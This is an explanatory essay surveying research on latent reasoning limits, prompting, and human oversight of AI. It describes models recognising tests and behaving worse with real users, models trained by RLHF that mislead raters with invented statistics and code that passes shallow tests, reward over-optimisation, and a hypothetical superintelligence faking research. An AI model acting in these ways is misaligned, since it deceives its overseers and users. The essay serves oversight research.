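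How long a question takes a person may also have little to do with how much reasoning it requires. Readers of *Think Fast* noticed that Opus 4.7 did well on questions that take people less than a minute and on those that take about an hour, but poorly on those that take five minutes. In the main set of short-answer questions, nearly all of those that take people more than half an hour came from one source, where the task is to judge whether a record of another AI's actions contains sabotage. A person has to read the record line by line, which probably took up much of the hour, whereas a model takes in the whole text in a single pass. The researchers replied that the trend stays about the same when they leave out any one benchmark, and that their full set of tasks contains more long ones. Neither reply shows that an hour spent reading a record is comparable to an hour spent on a proof.

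Recall is another difficulty, because a model trained on a problem, or a similar one, may remember an answer that a person would have to work out. Ward and colleagues included some factual questions and accept that their results don't reflect reasoning alone, but they think the many reasoning-heavy questions keep the overall figure fairly accurate.

Researchers can rule out recall by inventing the facts that a model has to combine, as in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024). For example, a model might learn who a fictional woman is married to and, separately, where her husband was born, and then be asked where her spouse was born. Without written reasoning, the models did no better than chance, although they could recall each fact perfectly.

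With real facts, the results depended on what linked the two. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training text. The best models combined the two facts 80% of the time when the link was a country, but only 5% when it was a year.

The order of the layers may explain this. A model can't look up the second fact until it has found the first. If it finds the first in a middle layer and the second is stored in an earlier one, the pass has already gone through that layer.

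Astra is much better at this but still has clear limits. It answered every question correctly on a benchmark that requires up to ten successive lookups, where GPT-5.5 had scored 63%. A user also tested it informally with newly written questions. One asked for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after. Astra was right in all 20 attempts, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was right 30% of the time. But when the question described Belgrade by reference to the river that flows through Einstein's birthplace, Astra's score fell to 20%. The user guessed that people who knew the facts would need less than two minutes for any of the questions Astra couldn't answer reliably. Yet Astra can often immediately solve a mathematics problem that would take a person ten times as long.

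### Two years of growth in five months

To see what the published growth rate implies, suppose GPT-5.5's three minutes kept doubling every 373 days. After two years, or 730 days, the horizon would be

3 × 2^(730/373) ≈ 11.6 minutes

The ends of the confidence interval give about 6 minutes and about an hour. Using data up to April 2026, Ward and colleagues projected around 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

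Astra seems to have passed the central projection for 2028 within about five months. The follow-up puts Astra's horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. It adds that Britain's AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes using mathematics alone.

The estimate is much less solid than the one for GPT-5.5, because the test was nearly too easy for Astra, which scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks. A curve fitted to its results on the short-answer questions gave a horizon of two and a half hours, with no useful upper limit. The curve was so flat that doubling the time a person needs for a question would lower Astra's chance of success only from 50% to about 45%. If human time affects the result so little, it isn't a good measure of how hard the questions are for the model.

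The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that would take people 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all. This brought the estimate down to 19 minutes. Leaving out the benchmarks on which Astra's scores hardly varied gave 9 minutes instead. One critic objected that nothing in the data justified assuming complete failure, and that Astra might well manage half of a new set of tasks lasting 2 to 4 hours. The critic said only that if Astra has a meaningful horizon at all, it is probably above 8 minutes.

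The objection seems right about the upper end. The estimate is steadier at a higher standard of reliability, because more of the real questions are in the relevant range. Astra completes tasks of about one minute 80% of the time if the imaginary benchmarks are left out, and tasks of about a minute and a half if they are included. Both lengths are still much longer than a glance. For someone who needs dependable answers, they are more relevant than the half-hour figure.

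Some of the improvement over GPT-5.5 may also come from how the researchers ran the test. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* notes that Astra received a different instruction, to answer from immediate recall, and had one attempt at each question, while earlier models had eight. The researchers doubt that either change matters much, and a different instruction seems unlikely to raise a model's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 1% to 55%.

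A change in design could explain why the old trend failed. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites a report by the technology publication The Information that Astra is a looped transformer, which sends its intermediate results through the same layers more than once before producing a token. A fact found on the first pass would then be available to the lower layers on the second. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts expect other companies to copy the technique and take it further.

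It is unclear how much of the gain comes from looping. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of computation in the company's current leading models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, the number of sequential steps has changed far less than the time horizon. Models must have become better at using the steps they have, or a second pass through the layers must help more than the number of steps it adds would suggest.

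Performance can improve without extra depth. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the end of each question, Astra's score on competition mathematics rose by about 12 percentage points. The numbers contribute nothing to the solution, and each pass had as many layers as before. The longer text probably helped by giving the model more positions at which to calculate in parallel.

Other designs could raise the limit on depth much further. Sheffield and colleagues find that depth has grown slowly across models with public parameters, mostly in line with the number of layers, and expect this to continue as long as developers only make standard transformers larger. Google's DiffusionGemma instead drafts many tokens and revises them over repeated passes. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that its longest chain of steps without readable text is up to 28.6 times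 as long as a comparable standard model's if people can't interpret the drafts, but only 1.1 times as long if they can. A growth rate measured on standard transformers would be little help in predicting what such a model could do without written reasoning.

The projection could also turn out too high if standard models run short of layers or data. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small models from scratch to combine two, three or four facts without written reasoning. The number of layers the models needed rose in proportion to the number of facts, but the training data they needed rose exponentially. If, for illustration, each additional fact tripled the data required, going from four facts to eight would require 81 times as much. Introducing the material in stages reduced the data needed but did not remove the problem.

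## Prompts that a person could follow

Showing a prompt to a colleague, as Anthropic advises, mainly catches prompts that leave something out. An older version of the rule, from when GPT-3 simply continued whatever text it received, is more demanding. The user has to write the beginning of a document that a person would finish by doing the task. This works because the model infers from the prompt what kind of document it is reading and who wrote it. A more capable model can infer more from the same words, including things the user never meant to convey.

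### Writing the beginning of a document

In the 2020 essay *GPT 3*, Gwern Branwen described interacting with the model as a kind of dialogue, quite unlike ordinary programming. Reynolds and McDonell (2021) turned this into a method in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*. They reasoned that a language model learns how people write, so its users should look for prompts that a human writer would complete by doing the desired task.

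Reynolds and McDonell tried this on French-to-English translation. OpenAI had found that GPT-3 translated much better when the prompt contained solved examples, and many people took this to mean that it was learning from them. Reynolds and McDonell suspected that the examples mostly showed GPT-3 which task to do. They scored its translations with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference version. On the larger of the two models they used, OpenAI's format scored 18.7 with no examples and 27.9 with ten. A bare layout, with "French:" before the sentence and "English:" on the next line, scored 33.3 with no examples. Another prompt, which introduced a masterful translator who "flawlessly translates the phrase", scored 32.9.

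Adding one solved example to the bare layout lowered its score to 27.6, because GPT-3 tended to treat the example as an earlier part of the same story. OpenAI's best score, 38.3 with 64 examples, was higher than any of these. The experiment supports the method, but it covers only one task and so doesn't show how widely the method applies.

In many of the failures under OpenAI's format, GPT-3 wrote another French sentence, or a row of underscores as if for a student to fill in, rather than a bad translation. Nobody who had agreed to translate a sentence would do that, but a person guessing how the page continued might well, since language textbooks are full of such exercises.

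Reynolds and McDonell therefore warned against imagining a single human writer. The model's probabilities cover all the ways that any person might continue the text. If a prompt tells the model to be thorough and to point out the user's mistakes, the result may be a comic dialogue in which the model always says the user is wrong. They thought it more reliable to present the conversation as one between a teacher and a student, because readers already know how such conversations go. They wanted a prompt to rule out unwanted continuations as well as allow the right one. This is harder to check than clarity, because a colleague can say whether a request makes sense but can't easily list every kind of document in which the same words might appear.

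### How a better predictor can give worse answers

A model fresh from pretraining has no direct information about who wrote the text in its prompt. If it predicts well, its output should behave as though it had weighed the possible sources. Writing *s* for a source, such as a specialist or a student who is bluffing,

P(continuation | prompt) = Σₛ P(continuation | s) × P(s | prompt)

The first factor is how likely that source is to write the continuation, with the question held fixed. The second is how likely the source is, given the prompt. The formula doesn't require the model to keep a list of authors.

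Suppose that only two kinds of people write pages like the one in the prompt. Experts give the right answer 90% of the time, and people imitating experts do so 40% of the time. A weak model can't tell them apart, so it gives each a weight of 50% and is right

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 65% of the time.

A stronger model notices two small details in the prompt, each of which is three times as common in the imitators' writing. If the details are independent, the odds are now nine to one in favour of an imitator. The stronger model puts 10% on the expert and is right

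0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 45% of the time.

The stronger model is still the better predictor. If one in ten such pages really is by an expert, the right answer follows 45% of the time. Pretraining penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever came next. If "right" and "wrong" are the only possible continuations, the stronger model's average penalty is about 0.69 and the weaker model's is about 0.77. Because pretraining rewards predicting the page accurately rather than answering the question correctly, it favours the stronger model even though that model gives the user fewer right answers.

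The same skill helps when the details of a prompt point to an expert. If the stronger model gives that source a weight of 95%, it is right 87.5% of the time. A real weak model would also reproduce fewer right answers than a strong one. Suppose it reproduces an expert's right answers only 50% of the time and an imitator's only 20%. It then scores 35% on both prompts, while the stronger model scores 45% on the bad one and 87.5% on the good one. The stronger model does better on both, but the quality of the prompt now changes the score by 42.5 points, even though a colleague might find the two prompts equally clear.

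Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' GPT Wrangling* describes what looks like an odd case of this kind of inference. A pseudonymous researcher called Janus found that GPT-3 sometimes made a mistake in a story, such as giving a Victorian character a cell phone. Its prediction of the next part then had to account for why a human author might have written that. With the right prompts, the characters gradually came to suspect that some sort of fiction engine was writing them. The report is anecdotal, but it shows how a detail that nobody intended as an instruction can change the direction of a text.

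### Code with subtle bugs

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested whether flaws in a prompt would lower the quality of a model's work. They used Codex, which OpenAI had made by training GPT models further on code that programmers had shared on GitHub. They gave Codex models of various sizes prompts with either good code or subtly buggy code, then ran tests on what the models wrote next.

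The models wrote worse code after the buggy prompts, and the gap grew with model size. Adding an instruction to write correct code helped a little but didn't close the gap. A programmer would know what to do after reading that instruction. Someone who overlooked the bugs would write ordinary code anyway, so being sensitive to them may have been a disadvantage in this experiment.

Chen and colleagues expected Codex to continue confused or insecure code with more of the same, even when it could do better. They called this misalignment. By their definition, a model is misaligned if it doesn't produce what the user wants even though it can produce it and can tell when the user wants it. Codex's results when prompted with good code suggested that it could produce what users wanted. Chen and colleagues assumed that, with a little extra training, it could also detect an instruction to write correct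 code.

They also considered a simpler explanation, that the bugs had confused Codex by being unlike anything in its training data. They thought this unlikely to matter much, because GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they had chosen common mistakes, such as single-character typing errors and loops that run one time too many or too few. These mistakes often let a program run but make it give the wrong answer. The gap also grew with model size, which counts somewhat against this explanation, because one would expect larger models to be less confused.

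*Inverse Scaling* (2023), which discusses the experiment as a case of unwanted imitation, points out that larger models still wrote more correct code overall, even after buggy prompts. Performance on buggy prompts worsened with size only relative to performance on clean ones, much as in the invented example where the stronger model scored higher on both prompts. A developer choosing between the models should still have taken the largest, but anyone who measured progress on clean prompts alone would have overestimated how much better it was on the untidy code that programmers work with.

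A drop in performance after a buggy prompt can also have a different cause. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) had models finish programs whose opening lines contained a potential bug. On one set of problems, the models' first-try success rates fell from 41.1–54.9% with clean openings to 0.5–3.1% with buggy ones. The best model's failed attempts showed two common patterns. Sometimes it wrote the same ending it would have written for the clean version, which is almost the opposite of imitating a careless programmer, and the bug then broke the program. Sometimes its output changed considerably, as if it had detected the bug, but it still failed to work around it.

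### When the likeliest author is a machine

A prompt can also make a human author seem unlikely. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) discusses what this could mean for models much more capable than those of the time. It compares a language model to a system that predicts what a camera will show. A user can give such a system only an observation, not a fact about the world, and the system infers what kind of world would have produced that observation.

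Hubinger and colleagues tried a small example on a version of GPT-3.5. When they gave it the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it began by explaining that no single solution exists, as most articles with that title probably would. When they attributed the same title to a more authoritative source, presenting it as a technical report from ARC, an AI alignment research organisation, the model wrote an introduction announcing a full solution. They acknowledge that this did not show the model was making its best attempt at a solution.

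As AI systems improve, very good work may become more likely to come from an AI than from a person. An exceptionally strong chess game in 1990 was almost certainly played by exceptional humans, but by 2022 a strong enough game almost certainly came from a computer. A prompt that asks for "the best possible" work could therefore lead a model to predict what an AI would write, even though the user had a human expert in mind.

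Hubinger and colleagues saw a hint of this when another version of GPT-3.5 wrote an unremarkable article on the future of AI and ended it by stating that an AI had written it. When they asked for the author at the top of the page instead, the model gave the name "Sophia". In the first case, it may have treated its own bland prose as evidence that the author was a machine. But the model's training after pretraining may also have made it more likely to call itself an AI, and authorship notes at the end of an article may be more typical of AI writing.

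The main concern is with prompts that ask for something people are very unlikely to produce. Suppose a model estimates a one-in-a-million chance that researchers will publish a full solution to AI alignment this year. Suppose it also estimates a one-in-100,000 chance that a hostile superintelligence already exists and would certainly publish a fake solution to manipulate readers. If the prompt presents such a solution as published, the odds are ten to one that the superintelligence wrote it. If the prompt instead presents a modest result that people have a 10% chance of publishing this year, the odds are 10,000 to one that a person wrote it, even if the superintelligence would be just as sure to fake that result.

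Hubinger and colleagues consider several ways to avoid this, such as describing a world in which a disaster has halted the production of computer chips. But each unlikely detail in the description makes a human author less likely relative to a system that could fake the whole scene. They also suggest asking for less, by using pretrained models in this way only for work that people could plausibly have done.

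No experiment has shown a model doing this, and the argument assumes that the model works as a predictor of documents, takes a prompt literally as an observation of the world, and assigns a non-negligible probability to hidden superintelligences. A model might instead identify the text as a prompt, in which case Hubinger and colleagues suggest it might continue by writing a longer one. They add that developers would have to fix this anyway, because a model that only extended people's prompts would be useless.

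### What instruction training changes

Most people now use models trained to follow instructions, and that training addresses much of the worry so far. A conversation separates the person asking from the system answering, so spelling mistakes in a question are little evidence of who will write the answer. Developers can also reward good answers whatever the question looks like. In the formula, this training can keep the weight on the expert near 95% for both careful and careless prompts, so the stronger model in the example answers either kind correctly 87.5% of the time.

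Chen and colleagues suggested three remedies for Codex: reinforcement learning from human feedback, removing buggy code from the training data, or labelling the data by quality and then asking the model for code with the highest label. Any of these would weaken the link between a flawed prompt and a flawed answer, so their 2021 result is poor evidence about how a current assistant handles a user's typing errors.

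The training directly affects how the model responds only to those differences between prompts that developers think to include. If they reward equally good answers to tidy and untidy questions, the model learns to ignore untidiness, but it may still respond to other features of a prompt. Hubinger and colleagues thought it plausible that many models with further training still work as predictors, though they were unsure whether this was the best way to understand reinforcement learning from human feedback. If it is, instruction training changes which source the model treats as likely but does not change the process of inference.

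In a short forum post, *A null hypothesis for explaining LLM pathologies*, Pfau proposes that models draw one such inference wrongly, about themselves. Nearly everyone who writes text can see well, remember earlier conversations and use tools reliably. Pretraining therefore gives a model overwhelming evidence that authors have these abilities, and Pfau argues that the model acts as if it has them too. It may insist on a plainly wrong description of a picture, much as a person can go for years without discovering that they are colour-blind. People usually find out from a test designed to detect it, and on Pfau's account a model needs specific training for each ability it lacks.

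If Pfau is right, a prompt can pass the colleague test and still go wrong. A colleague who reads "use the same format as last week" will either remember the format or say they have forgotten it. A model with no record of last week may write as though it remembers. Pfau presents the idea as a default explanation for surprising failures, without an experiment to test it. The idea implies that models should improve at one ability at a time. Pfau sees some sign of this in Google's Gemini 3, which seemed to him to have mostly overcome the problem for images but not for memory across conversations.

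The idea gives no clear reason to expect the problem to get worse with scale. A better predictor might assign a higher probability to a human author, or it might learn from text about language models that it isn't human.

### Recognising a test

A model can also infer whether it is being tested. Developers try out prompts and models on made-up tasks and use the results to predict what will happen with real users. A person could follow these tasks, but they may contain signs that they are artificial, and a model that responds to those signs may behave differently in real use.

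Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. After each record, they asked a model up to five yes-or-no questions about where it came from, such as whether the exchange seemed to have arisen naturally. Each record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The researchers then calculated the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen test would score higher than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

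The results ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model scored highest. OpenAI's scores, for example, rose from 0.78 to 0.83. Li and colleagues also describe an earlier benchmark by Needham and colleagues (2025), with 1,000 records from 61 sources. The best of nine models reached 0.83 on that benchmark, and 0.95 on records of AI agents carrying out tasks. The two studies used different records and questions, so the rise from 0.83 to 0.89 does not measure a year's progress.

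These figures show how well models can tell whether a record is a test when asked, but not how often they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. Some models' written reasoning gives partial evidence of how often they consider it unprompted. According to Li and colleagues, the safety-testing organisation Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of runs designed to detect scheming. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) adds that the same model often understood the precise purpose of such tests. Anthropic reported that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training.

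That last result is directly relevant to the reply about instruction training, because the rise happened during the process that was supposed to make the model more useful. Li and colleagues also cite Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), who found that similar reasoning emerged in OpenAI's o3 purely from reinforcement learning meant to improve its capabilities.

A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the numbers that pass between layers in six models. In every model, the classifier could separate test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. This shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. However, Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which strengthening or removing the internal signals associated with recognising a test changed safety-relevant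 behaviour. At least in those models, recognising a test seems to be one of the causes of behaviour.

The change could go in either direction. A model might behave well because it is in a test, or behave badly because nothing in a simulation has real consequences. For an invented case of the first kind, suppose a model breaks a rule in 1% of the tasks it takes for tests and 10% of those it takes for real. A weak model that guesses at random breaks the rule in 5.5% of tasks in both settings, so the test gives an accurate picture. A stronger model identifies 90% of tests correctly and mistakes 10% of real tasks for tests. In testing, it breaks the rule

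0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9% of the time,

and in real use

0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 10% = 9.1% of the time.

A developer comparing the two models would see the rate fall by about two-thirds, while the rate for real users had risen by about two-thirds.

Developers could try to make their tests more realistic, but they may not know which details to change. Li and colleagues had six models judge how much real coding sessions by the same six models looked like tests. Every judge found Claude Opus 4.5's sessions the least like tests. Which model produced a session accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores, mostly because of the model's style rather than its users' requests. A colleague checking whether the instructions were clear would have no reason to look for signs of a particular model's style.

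## Untrained people as judges of a model's work

Developers rely on people to check a model's output, and assume that people can recognise a good answer even when they could not have produced it. This assumption works when an answer is quick to check, as with a completed sudoku, or when the reader's own reaction is what counts, as with a joke. It is less reliable when an answer is long or specialised and the reader has little time. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that feedback on models often comes from untrained, anonymous users who spend perhaps a minute on each judgement.

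### How ratings train a model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Training takes far more judgements than people could supply, so developers use these choices to train a reward model, which predicts what a person would prefer. It gives each answer a score, *r*, and usually turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

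P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

When a reward model gives two answers equal scores, the probability that a person prefers either one is set at 50%. A lead of one point raises the probability for the higher-scoring answer to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. Developers adjust the reward model until these probabilities fit the choices people made, then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

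A bad answer can get a high score because the reward model mispredicted people's preferences, or because people prefer the bad answer. More ratings make the reward model better at predicting people's preferences, including the mistaken ones.

This matters more as models improve. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 40 are right, 50 contain mistakes that a rater can see and 10 contain mistakes that the rater can't see. The rater approves 50 answers. Training then gets rid of every visible mistake, and the rater approves all 100. The ratings are the same whether the model learned to answer the 50 visibly wrong questions correctly, which would make 90 of its answers right, or learned to hide those mistakes, which would leave only 40 right.

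Which of these happens depends on what is easier for the model to learn. On simple tasks, being right is often the easiest way to satisfy a rater. But as models take on work that their raters could not do, the raters would miss more of the mistakes a model could make. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. People could not reliably tell whether that code was safe to run.

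### Catching mistakes with the model's help

An experiment on supervising a model that knows more than its supervisors needs someone who can grade the results. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a solution she called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task on which the model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts then check how well they did.

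In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version with a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant. One set of multiple-choice questions came from the MMLU benchmark, which draws on practice exams from high-school to professional level. The other tested comprehension of stories of about 5,000 words. A story would normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes per question. They could ask the assistant anything, and it was given the story.

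| Who answered | Exam questions correct | Timed story questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, answering at once | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, using the best of 20 attempts at written reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

No experts took part, so the last row gives published estimates.

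People working with the model did better than the people or the model did alone, so they caught some of its mistakes on questions they could not have answered themselves. According to their notes, some asked about each option in a separate conversation and looked for contradictions. Others asked for a quotation from the story and then searched the text for it. They learned to trust the model on historical facts and to distrust its arithmetic.

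But the design made the participants' job easier than developers' would be with a model beyond human experts. Bowman and colleagues revealed the correct answer after every question, so participants could learn which strategies worked. Each task had only five participants, and the researchers dropped one from each group who had done far better than the others without help (84% on the exam questions and 89% on the stories). Including them would have broken the assumption that the model knew more than its supervisors. Their scores also show how much ordinary people can vary in what they can do without help.

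Help from the model also raised people's average confidence on the exam questions, from 54% to 80%. The combined vote had maximum confidence on 84 of these questions, and about 16 of those answers were wrong. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept plausible-sounding false claims because they knew too little to check them. The researchers concluded that the method was not good enough for high-stakes use.

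### Wrong answers that look right

The assistant that Bowman's participants questioned had not first been trained to win approval on the same task. Wen and colleagues tested the effect of such training. Like Bowman, they used questions about long stories, but each question had two options, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. In one version, the reward model had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments. In another, it had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick which of two models' answers they prefer.

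A third version used programming problems. In a pilot study, people mostly checked a program by running two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

The evaluators were better qualified than the untrained person the rule describes. Wen and colleagues hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, to judge answers about the stories, and ten computing and engineering students with Python experience to judge the programs. Evaluators had three minutes for each answer, with access to the story, or ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own test cases. They earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

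| Task and source of reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers they accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval of the models' answers rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. In the first row, evaluators choosing between two options ended up doing worse than chance.

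The evaluators' comments and test cases help explain this. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one option and ended up defending the other. Afterwards, it argued consistently for the wrong option and backed it with invented statistics. Its wrong programs had typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but after training some passed all of the evaluator's tests. The programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on the tests.

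A later analysis of the code casts doubt on what caused these changes. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the reward models scored arguments about the stories without seeing the stories. The language model saw only the beginning of each story, which in about 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The language model could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and the reward model had no way to check whether it did. The programming version had a milder form of this flaw, with roughly a third of the problem descriptions cut short.

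Chandna and colleagues reran the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model, written reasoning and complete stories for both models. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or rerun the other two versions. They do not dispute the general worry, and say that systems trained on users' feedback have already learned to mislead people.

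The original experiment is therefore poor evidence about how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. It is better evidence about the evaluators because, regardless of the flaws in training, people who could consult the story accepted around two-thirds of the wrong answers when a model argued well for them. Neither study tested the case that matters most for very capable models, in which the model can see everything it needs to answer and the judge can't. Being right helped the model when both had the complete story, but it may help less when only the model can tell which answer is right.

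### Accuracy and persuasion

A model that could persuade people better than any human advocate would be a problem for anyone who has to judge its work. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments totalling 18,978 conversations. In the first, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI trying to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with that of people who had chatted about something unrelated.

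Randomly chosen members of the public raised agreement by 4.7 points. The best performers from a persuasion tournament raised it by 7.2, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3. The AI systems beat the debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had helped choose the policies, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000.

In a second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned and practised against the AI. They could also see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. This narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The AI was about as persuasive as the coached debaters when it was restricted to messages of about 51 words, sent at the speed of a human writer (the 95% confidence interval for the difference was −1.7 to +1.6 points). Without the limit, the AI wrote 294 words per message and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation,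 compared with about 12 when restricted.

The AI was also better at persuading people to donate. When people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a conversation with the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the same charity increased it by about 7 pence.

Changing someone's view of a policy is different from getting them to accept a wrong answer, and nobody asked these participants to check facts. But two results are relevant to ratings. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up, which would account for about 0.25% of the variation. People's feeling that they had learned a lot was also as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. If raters choose whichever of two answers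 looks more informative, a reward model trained on their choices will probably learn to favour answers that make many claims, whether or not the claims are true.

Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically undetectable. This fading makes the results somewhat less worrying for elections, but it doesn't help with training, because raters usually judge an answer as soon as they have read it.

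### When the score rises and quality falls

Even if raters never made a mistake, a reward model would only approximate their judgement, and a language model can exploit the difference. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed far more ratings than they could buy, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as true quality. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its choices between pairs of answers.

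The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-*n* selection, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. As *n* grows, the selected answers become less typical of the original model. Researchers measure this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when nothing has changed. For best-of-*n* it equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, using the natural logarithm. If *d* is the square root of the divergence, Gao and colleagues found that true quality follows the curve

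R(d) = d(a − bd)

where *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the results for each reward model. The slope of the curve is *a* − 2*bd*, so quality peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*), where it equals *a*²/(4*b*). At *d* = *a*/*b*, it is back where it started.

With the invented values *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25, the peak is at *d* = 2. The last column assumes that the reward model's own score rises linearly with *d*, as it roughly did in the experiments at high divergence.

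| Answers to choose from (*n*) | *d* | True quality | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 | 1.18 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 3.16 |

Choosing from 60,000 answers gives a worse result than choosing from ten, even though the reward model's score is more than two and a half times as high. Someone who watched only that score would think the answers were steadily improving.

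Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall. If the model's score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, an answer that scores two points above average is only one point better on average, because the other point is noise. A higher score still means a better answer on average. For quality to fall, something must go wrong specifically with extreme answers. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and selection will then favour answers so long that the rule no longer holds.

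The two constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, roughly with the logarithm of its number of parameters. Larger reward models had a smaller *b*, so quality peaked later. If *b* were half as large in the example and *a* stayed the same, the peak would move to *d* = 4 and be twice as high. Reaching it would take about 24 million answers per question, so quality would keep rising for any practical number of answers.

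Developers usually train the language model with reinforcement learning instead of selecting from its answers. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted a slightly different curve, R(d) = d(a − b log d), which also rises and then falls. Collecting new ratings during training should help. Gao and colleagues' calculation suggests that splitting the same total distance *d* into *k* rounds, each with a new reward model, would add *bd* log *k* to the final quality if *a* and *b* stay the same from round to round.

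*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds the same pattern in training methods that use people's preferences directly, without a separate reward model, and the reinforcement-learning curve fits these methods too. In the same study, correcting for length did not reduce the over-optimisation and may have made it worse, even though it seems a natural remedy given that shorter messages took away the AI's advantage in persuasion.

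More ratings raise the limit only slowly. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), performance grows roughly with the square root of either the divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. When the logarithm is smaller, going from 100,000 comparisons to a million increases the achievable improvement by about 10%, since √(log 1,000,000 / log 100,000) is about 1.10.

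These curves are encouraging in one way, because they make the failure predictable. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. They also compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that quality peaked at almost the same divergence, so the larger model did not exploit the reward model any sooner. But two sizes are too few to show a trend. Gao and colleagues warn that the laws may break down once models are capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, which theirs were not. That would be a galaxy-brain failure in the sense used here, and a curve fitted to weaker models would not reveal it, because those models are not capable of it.

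All three studies used a large model in place of human judges. The results therefore measure how far a reward model departs from its judge, but not the judge's own mistakes, such as preferring an answer that only appears to be what the judge wanted.

### Learning more than the teacher knows

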